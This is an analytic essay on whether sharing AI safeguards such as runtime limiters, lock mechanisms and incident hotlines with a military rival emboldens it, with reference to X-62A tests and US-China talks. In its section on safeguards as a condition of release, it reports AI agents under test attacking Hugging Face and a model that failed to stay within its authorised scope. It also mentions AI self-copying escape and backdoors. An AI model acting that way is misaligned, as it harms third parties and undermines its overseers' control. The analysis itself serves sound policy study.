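
Here $h$ is the safety margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and $\beta$ sets how suddenly the system reacts as the margin shrinks. Suppose the margin is measured in seconds and $\beta$ is 0.5. With 10 seconds left, the pilot's command makes up more than 99% of the mixture. With 2 seconds left, its share is 63%, and at zero the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

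In September 2024 the Test Pilot School tested Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. In another, the load exceeded the 4 g limit by only a fraction of a g.

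These flights show that a safeguard can enforce the limits of the flight envelope while leaving a pilot free to use most of it. They do not show that pilots would use more of the envelope, because the experimenters told the pilot to push against the limits. The flights also did not test Guardrails with an AI in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related system to constrain a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

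How much a safeguard adds to combat strength depends partly on whether it trips abruptly at a limit or mixes in corrections gradually. If a trip takes the controller out of the fight, commanders have a reason to plan missions well away from the limit. A system that only bends the flight path near the limit makes it practical to keep flying there. An opponent would therefore want to know which kind of safeguard a force had, even if both kinds prevented the same number of accidents.

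### From the test aircraft to uncrewed combat aircraft

The Test Pilot School has since given the X-62A harder tasks. Lockheed Martin used it to test an AI that evades missiles, and said its engineers could develop and test updates in hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). In April 2026 another AI agent used live infrared data to intercept other aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel programme, the school installed an outside developer's agent and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

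These tests partly answer a criticism in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which said that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents and contested environments. The infrared tests addressed the lack of real-world sensors, but intercepting an aircraft on a test range is still very different from fighting an enemy who jams the sensors and shoots back.

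The Air Force wants to use what it learns in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters, and it plans to buy more than a thousand of them. Aeronautics Magazine's *US Military's AI Dogfighting Program Gets Major Boost With Raytheon Radar Upgrade* reports that two designs, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A, were in flight testing and that the Air Force planned to choose between them around the third quarter of 2026.

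These aircraft will have no safety pilot to take over after a trip, so the trusted backup must be software or a distant operator, whose radio link an enemy may jam. An accident also does less harm when there is no crew aboard. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that leaders might deliberately escalate a crisis if they saw uncrewed systems as less dangerous to deploy, partly because they expected fewer casualties.

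In the earlier model of a single commander, aggressiveness depends on the expected cost of accidents, so making each accident half as costly has the same effect on it as a safeguard that halves their probability. The accident record differs, however. With $n=2$ and $m=3$ as before, the results are:

| Change | Aggressiveness | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard halves accidents at any given aggressiveness | × 1.19 | × 0.71 |
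| Each accident costs half as much | × 1.19 | × 1.41 |
| Both | × 1.41 | unchanged |

If an air force introduced AI safeguards and removed its pilots at the same time, an observer might see a level accident rate and conclude that the safeguards had failed. In this example, the safeguards would have worked as designed, but the air force would have become 41% more aggressive.

### What armed forces say about safety and speed

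American officials often say that safety and speed support each other. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the X-62A "a flight test accelerator" because engineers can make rapid changes to it safely. Kohler describes the 2026 tests as part of the "safe acceleration" of AI. The Defense Department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI argued more broadly that military personnel would not use AI effectively unless they trusted it. On this view, testing builds trust and trust leads to wider use, so a safeguard increases the amount of AI in the force even if no single system is used more boldly.

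Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who led one of the Air Force's test organisations, was more cautious. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, he says that skipping tests would shift all the risk to combat units, while endless testing would reduce the risk but never deliver anything. He presents safety and speed as a balance in which more of one can mean less of the other.

The department's leadership went further in January 2026. In its AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the department was by then called, promised to accelerate American dominance in military AI. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memorandum's instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team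 Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, said it would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation, among other areas, as operational risks. He set up a team with authority to waive requirements not set by law.

One department can hold both attitudes. The memorandum mainly criticizes delay, and a monitor that lets engineers change software overnight saves time, unlike a review that holds up a finished system. The X-62A tests of stronger safety rules took place three months after the memorandum. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) also describes a standing American directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

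If the department follows the memorandum, safety concerns will hold it back less than before. New safeguards would then speed it up less, as in the models of competition, unless commanders quietly remain more cautious than the memorandum calls for.

Chinese statements put more weight on control. Xi Jinping has called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", but China's official position, as summarised by Qi, a scholar at Peking University, is that military AI should be safe, reliable, controllable and under human control. Qi calls AI a force multiplier that may also become a "risk amplifier".

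Stokes identifies an obstacle to using AI that is specific to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party. Commanders may hesitate to use an AI system they do not fully control, because they cannot easily predict or explain what it will do. But Stokes also thinks Chinese leaders might trust programmable machines more than people, and finds it unclear which tendency will be stronger.

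If the first prevails, a safeguard that made AI more predictable could have a large effect on its use by removing a political objection, even if it prevented few accidents. That would be the Chinese counterpart to the American argument about trust. However, Stokes is an American analyst and Qi is a civilian academic, so neither can establish how PLA commanders would react.

These are all statements of intent, and officials who want money for safety work have a reason to promise that it will also bring speed. To measure the effect, an analyst would need to compare how long similar systems with and without runtime assurance took to get from first test to an operational unit. Even then, earlier fielding would not mean that the force made decisions or attacked faster in battle.

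### Safeguards as a condition of release

Civilian AI companies provide clearer examples of safeguards determining whether a system goes into use. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the American company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

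In early September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own risk scale. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The restrictions therefore came with a model that OpenAI considered more dangerous in cybersecurity than any it had released before.

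Later that month the company stopped training its most capable models after further incidents with its agents. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

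If better safeguards lead OpenAI to release the successor, users will get a more powerful system as well as a safer one. *Notes on risk compensation* expects this response from a laboratory that has been holding back out of fear. The evidence is limited, because a company explaining its own delays is likely to stress safety over lawsuits or bad publicity, and competition can weaken the conditions it sets for release. In February 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported.

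These cases show that safeguards can control when and to whom a developer releases a model, but they provide no evidence on whether an armed force would fight faster if it used the model.

### Safeguards that slow a force

Some safeguards directly reduce the tempo of attacks. Suppose an AI system identifies 60 possible targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one. The officer can approve at most 12 an hour, even if the software becomes faster. Checking all 60 would take five officers.

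It could also shorten the check. At 20 seconds a target, one officer could get through 180 an hour, but would do little more than confirm what the computer had found. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported a similar practice in Gaza, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they still had to confirm each target, but the pressure to work quickly removed most of the value of doing so.

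People weakened the safeguard because it hindered their work, so this would not be risk compensation. A donor could easily overestimate the benefit of sharing such a procedure, since a rival at war might keep the check formally in place but spend less time on it.

Refusals also limit what a military can do with AI. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack is no use for that task, however capable it is. If its refusals are too broad, it may also refuse to help defend a network, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

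Geographic limits have a more mixed effect. A geofence slows operations at the edge of the area because it stops an uncrewed aircraft from chasing an enemy across a border, and an enemy who discovers the boundary can shelter behind it. An altitude floor like the one in the Guardrails tests would prevent a pilot from diving below it to escape a missile, and an opponent could easily predict a level turn away from the boundary. But a commander who trusts the geofence may let the aircraft act inside it without requiring permission each time, which speeds up operations there.

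It is therefore hard to tell from a safeguard's name how it will affect tempo. Suppose two forces both require a person to approve attacks. The one that requires approval for every shot will fight more slowly than it would without the rule. The other, which has an officer approve an area and a time for its drones, may fight faster than a force whose commanders were too worried about autonomous weapons to use them.

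### When nobody is holding back

Russia and Ukraine both use large numbers of small attack drones that are destroyed when they hit their target. Some carry software that keeps them on course after jamming cuts the link to the operator. These drones have no crew, cost little compared with an aircraft and are not meant to return, so the fear of losing them hardly restrains anyone from using them.

In these conditions, forces are probably close to the performance boundary, where the risk of accidents does little to restrain them, so reducing that risk would do little to change how they act. A device that prevents a drone from exploding while soldiers prepare it for launch would save some soldiers' lives, but it would give their commander little reason to launch more drones if the supply of drones already limits how many can be launched.

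Other safeguards for the same drones could still change how a force fights. Suppose a commander forbids automatic targeting within two kilometres of friendly troops because the software cannot tell one side's vehicles from the other's. If a new identification system let the commander cut that distance to 500 metres, the drones could attack enemy vehicles much closer to the front line. The force would not be at its boundary in where it uses its drones, even though it was already launching all of them.

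Predicting a safeguard's effect requires knowing which danger, if any, is keeping a force from using AI in a particular way. Stokes found in early 2024 that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have a meaningful degree of AI-enabled autonomy. Better monitors would have made little difference at that time if the technology did not yet work well enough, but if autonomous weapons worked and commanders were afraid of losing control of them, better monitors could have led to their use.

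## The case for and against giving a rival AI safeguards

A commentary that RAND published in January 2025 assumes that unreliability is part of what keeps China from using AI more widely. It considers how American experts could work with Chinese ones on AI safety without passing on technology, and warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". People are more likely to use AI in strategically important work, including military work, if they find it robust and controllable. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

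1. The rival holds back from using AI partly because its AI is unreliable.
2. The safeguard removes that reason for restraint.
3. The rival then uses AI more widely or faster.
4. The donor loses more from this than it gains from fewer spillover accidents.

RAND expects several kinds of harm. China could become a stronger competitor, slightly safer but still unreliable AI could enter military use and cause a crisis, or an accident in China could spread beyond its borders. Accidents and accidental crises would become more likely only if the wider use of AI caused more of them than the safeguard prevented, which means an offset above 100%. The civilian studies did not establish an offset that large, although it is possible in some of the models.

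*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four related risks. Joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up with the leader. It could also expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give a hostile participant the chance to plant a backdoor. None of the four is called risk compensation. The closest the paper comes to that idea is a remark that safety research may increase a system's "suitability for deployment".

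Most of these risks would exist even if the rival became no bolder. RAND gives two examples. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks can also help developers train a model to carry them out. Research into the inner workings of neural networks aims to show whether a system is safe, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. A donor could therefore reject the seatbelt argument and still have good reasons not to share.

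### Whether the rival is holding back

RAND offers no evidence that China's forces hold back because they find AI unreliable. Stokes gives the idea some support by suggesting that PLA commanders may hesitate to use systems they do not fully control.

The rival may also field the system without the safeguard. The American memorandum of January 2026 told the armed forces to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and Chinese leaders could reach the same conclusion. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state in that position has a strong motive to take risks. If it is already taking them, a safeguard would mostly prevent accidents, because the state has little restraint left to lose.

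A donor who cannot tell which kind of rival it faces can weigh the two possibilities. In the earlier example of the donor's test, the safeguard reduced the donor's expected loss from spillover accidents over a decade by 0.59 and made a restrained rival 19% more aggressive. With a rival at its performance boundary, the expected loss would fall by 1 and aggressiveness would not change. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival is restrained. Sharing then pays as long as $H$, the donor's expected wartime loss for each unit of the rival's aggressiveness, is below

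$$H^{*}=\frac{0.59\,q+1\,(1-q)}{0.19\,q}$$

| Probability that the rival is restrained | Highest $H$ at which sharing pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 8.4 |
| 25% | 19 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the amount of harm a donor can tolerate depends on this premise. A donor who thinks restraint is as likely as not can tolerate almost three times as much harm from added aggressiveness as a donor who is sure of restraint. If a restrained rival would respond as strongly as the force in the evenly matched contest did, the limit rises even more steeply, from 0.15 to about 2.7.

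Before the donor decides whether to share safeguards, intelligence services could look for signs that the rival is limiting its use of AI weapons. An army that has working autonomous drones but keeps them away from its own troops, or flies them only over empty ranges, is probably worried about what they might do, while one that has already mixed them with crewed units probably isn't.

### Whether the safeguard would remove the restraint

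A safeguard removes only the fear it addresses. A geofence, for example, does not reassure a commander who thinks the enemy will jam his drones, or a party leader who worries about which officers control them.

The recipient also has to trust the safeguard. A Chinese air force would have good reason to suspect a backdoor in American flight software, and might refuse it or spend years testing it. Early nuclear locks avoided much of this problem. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, and Soviet engineers could build their own. A published method for limiting an AI controller would likewise be easier to trust than a finished product, because the recipient could build its own version. But the method would be available to every other state too, so the donor could not attach conditions to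 it.

Another objection is that China's researchers will soon discover most of the same techniques themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up.

The rival's ability to build the safeguard itself is a weaker reason to share it than it seems. If the rival would build it within two years without help, sharing affects only those two years of the decade. Sharing then prevents about a fifth as many accidents as it would if the rival could not build the safeguard in that decade, but it also adds only a fifth as much wartime risk. The donor's test therefore gives the same answer, and the decision matters less.

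One-time costs and benefits do not shrink in this way. For example, a secret revealed during the work stays revealed. RAND thinks that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later, a benefit that could outlast the two years. Timing could also change whether the benefits outweigh the costs if war or a serious accident were unusually likely while only the donor would have had the safeguard.

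### Bolder but more predictable

The X-62A test programme is the clearest evidence that a safeguard leads to wider use of AI, but it was American and took place in peacetime. Chinese engineers would probably respond similarly, since they also have to persuade cautious officials to approve flights, but nobody has shown that an operational force does the same.

A rival that uses AI more widely may still be less dangerous in a crisis if its systems do what its leaders intend. A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. More reliable systems would cause fewer such mistakes.

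However, as accidents become rarer, each remaining incident looks more suspicious. Suppose a rival's drones cross the border by accident ten times a year and on purpose once. The defender knows that any given crossing has a 91% chance of being an accident, so it can usually wait. Then the rival adopts a geofence that stops nine of the ten accidents. Two crossings a year remain, and each has a 50% chance of being deliberate. If the defender used force against 5% of crossings before and uses it against 50% now, it will still attack a stray drone once every two years on average, even though the geofence prevents nine accidents a year.

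The figures are invented, and a less nervous defender would do better. But reliability alone may not make a crisis safer, especially if the rival also acts faster and leaves the defender less time to find out what happened. Reliability helps more if the defender can ask what happened.

### When the donor has the safeguard too

A supporter of sharing might reply that the donor has the same safeguard, so neither side gains an advantage. This is true of joint research that gives both forces something new. It is not true of a donor handing over a safeguard that its own forces already use. The evenly matched contest from the earlier models, with a safeguard that would halve accidents if behaviour did not change, illustrates the difference:

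| Who has the safeguard | Donor's aggressiveness | Rival's aggressiveness | Rival's accidents | Donor's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Only the donor | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 59% |
| Both | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 50% |

If the two forces develop the safeguard together, they move from the top row to the bottom one, and their chances stay equal. If the donor already has the safeguard, sharing it moves them from the middle row to the bottom one. The donor loses its lead, and the rival's accidents rise slightly because the rival had been pushing a little less hard when its opponent was stronger. The donor therefore gains nothing by sharing in this contest. The result would be different if the rival were already at its performance boundary.

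The donor's gain also depends on what kind of accident the safeguard prevents. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably lowers the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. A system that escaped control could harm every country, so nearly all such accidents would be spillover accidents, and the loss from each could be enormous. The case for sharing this technique is therefore much stronger than the case for sharing a device that stops fighter jets from hitting hillsides, even if both embolden the recipient equally.

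### Five safeguards compared

The table applies the donor's test to five safeguards. "Measured" means that someone has observed the effect or something close to it, and "reasoned" means that the judgement follows from how the safeguard works. Nobody has measured any of these effects in a rival's forces.

| Safeguard | Spillover accidents | Operating envelope | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime limiter | Fewer, if it enforces borders and distances (reasoned) | Wider (measured in one American test programme, without a comparison) | Faster development (measured in the same programme); effect in combat unknown |
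| Friend-identification aid | Fewer only if it recognises outsiders too (reasoned) | Wider, with fire at longer range (reasoned) | Faster (reasoned; one live-fire experiment measured only that the aid's reliability affected shooting) |
| Calibrated hand-over to a human | Fewer than with no human check, more than with a check on every target (reasoned) | Wider (reasoned) | Up to several times faster if it replaces a full check (reasoned) |
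| Authorisation lock | Fewer unauthorised attacks, possibly more mistaken ones (reasoned) | Wider if weapons move closer to use (reasoned from ambiguous histories) | Slower at the moment of use, faster if it replaces separate storage (reasoned) |
| Incident hotline | As many, but less likely to escalate (reasoned) | Little change (reasoned) | Little change (reasoned) |

A runtime limiter (the monitor and backup controller used in runtime assurance) protects the donor only if it enforces the right limits, such as keeping a drone away from foreign ships and out of foreign airspace. The donor should therefore prefer to share the parts that enforce borders and safe distances. The rival would still set the boundaries, however, and could move them in a war.

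Friend-identification aids are a poor choice for sharing. The rival's soldiers would carry the transponders, but the donor's soldiers and civilians would not. If the rival's troops became more willing to fire at anyone without a transponder, they could accidentally shoot more civilians and donor soldiers even as friendly fire fell. A shared signal that also marked neutral ships and civilian aircraft would be better for the donor, but many military units would refuse to broadcast their positions to an enemy.

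With a calibrated hand-over, the AI system acts alone when it is confident and refers the remaining cases to a person. "Calibrated" means that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. The effect on tempo depends on what the procedure replaces. The system described earlier identifies 60 possible targets an hour, and an officer can check 12 of them. If it refers only the 12 doubtful ones, one officer can keep up and the force can deal with all 60. But if the system is wrong about 2% of the other 48, the force makes about one mistaken attack an hour that a full check might have prevented.

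Now suppose that the same force had previously let the system attack all 60 targets without any check, and that six were mistakes. If five of those six were among the doubtful cases, the hand-over prevents most of the mistakes and slows the force slightly. The same safeguard could therefore increase a cautious rival's firepower but restrain a reckless one. In the driver-assistance experiments, people often reacted too late when they had to take over, so the safeguard may prevent fewer of a reckless rival's mistakes than this calculation implies.

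An authorisation lock on an armed drone could require a code from headquarters before the weapon would fire. Headquarters might then station armed drones closer to the border, though it is uncertain from the nuclear record whether locks have ever had this effect. A donor would benefit most from giving locks to a rival whose weapons were already close to use, because that rival would have little caution left to give up.

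A hotline reduces the harm an accident does rather than its probability. If it halves the expected harm, the donor in the example gains 1 over the decade, as much as it would from halving the number of accidents, and the rival need not become bolder. The hotline also protects the rival from the donor's accidents. But a state could abuse it by calling a deliberate attack an accident. A hotline also makes other safeguards less valuable to the donor, because each accident they prevent would have done less harm. For the restrained rival, the highest $H$ at which the donor benefits from sharing the original safeguard falls from 3.1 to about 1.5. A state that plans to offer both should therefore set up the hotline first and then reconsider whether to share the original safeguard.

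### Procedures can embolden a rival too

Sharing rules or experience instead of technology does not fully avoid the problem of risk compensation. RAND favours exchanges on non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risk or run a safety institute. It says these would generally not leak the most sensitive technical details, but concedes that some could still encourage risk-taking, as seatbelts and brakes can.

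The concession makes sense, because officials often hold back a new system when they have no accepted way to approve it. A good checklist for testing autonomous aircraft could give a Chinese general the confidence to approve them. A detailed report on an American accident could help his engineers avoid repeating it and bring their own system into service sooner.

Even a hotline could have a small effect of this kind. A captain who knows that his government can quickly explain a collision may sail closer to foreign ships. The effect should be weaker than for a limiter, because the hotline doesn't protect the captain's own ship.

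### The policy options

Withholding safeguards altogether best fits the Trump administration's general approach. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees keeping the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. However, both were speaking about AI in general, and the administration has been willing to discuss safety. The donor's test supports withholding if the rival is restrained, evenly matched with the donor and unlikely to have accidents that harm outsiders.

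A less restrictive policy would share only safeguards that do not raise the rival's tempo. Bucknall and colleagues come close to this when they sort research areas by risk and judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations of AI systems. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model is unlikely to make the model more capable. But their criteria do not include tempo. The hand-over example shows that a list of safeguards that do not raise tempo would be hard to draw up, because the donor would need to know how the rival operates now as well as what each safeguard does.

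Sharing procedures and incident reports has the widest support. RAND calls it the safer option and says the United States could learn from China, whose three existing regulations on AI systems all required some form of incident reporting. The Tsinghua scholar favours joint exercises and narrow exchanges on safety evaluation, terminology and incidents, and considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident", so that each country's reports would be useful to the other.

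The last option is to tie sharing to limits on deployment, as in the bargain between a leader and a laggard that Stafford and Trager modelled. A donor might offer a limiter on condition that the rival kept its autonomous weapons a certain distance from the border. The donor could check this fairly well with satellites, because drones need bases and vehicles. A promise that an officer would approve every attack is much harder to check, since the approval happens inside a command post or a computer. Bucknall and colleagues say that current methods for formally proving what an AI system will do are inadequate for complex autonomous agents, and warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed verification tool. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

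In principle, conditional sharing is the most attractive policy because it directly addresses the added aggressiveness, but it is practical only for limits the donor can observe. For everything else, sharing procedures is the better choice, provided the donor checks whether a procedure is what the rival's approval process has been missing.

### US–China talks on AI

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, focusing on military uses. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents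 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The dialogue is part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that their teams had held a first session by the end of the trade talks of 20 to 23 September. After Xi's state visit later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments set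 the next session for November and promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but they do not promise to share any safeguard.

Bessent went somewhat further on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would mean sharing procedures, and whether it also helped either side deploy AI sooner would depend on the details. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

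Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The evidence for the military agreement is therefore Bessent's description of it.

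Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The answer would greatly affect tempo, since approving an operation in advance hardly slows it.

The incident channel faces similar questions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need to make its companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of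 mid-November, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
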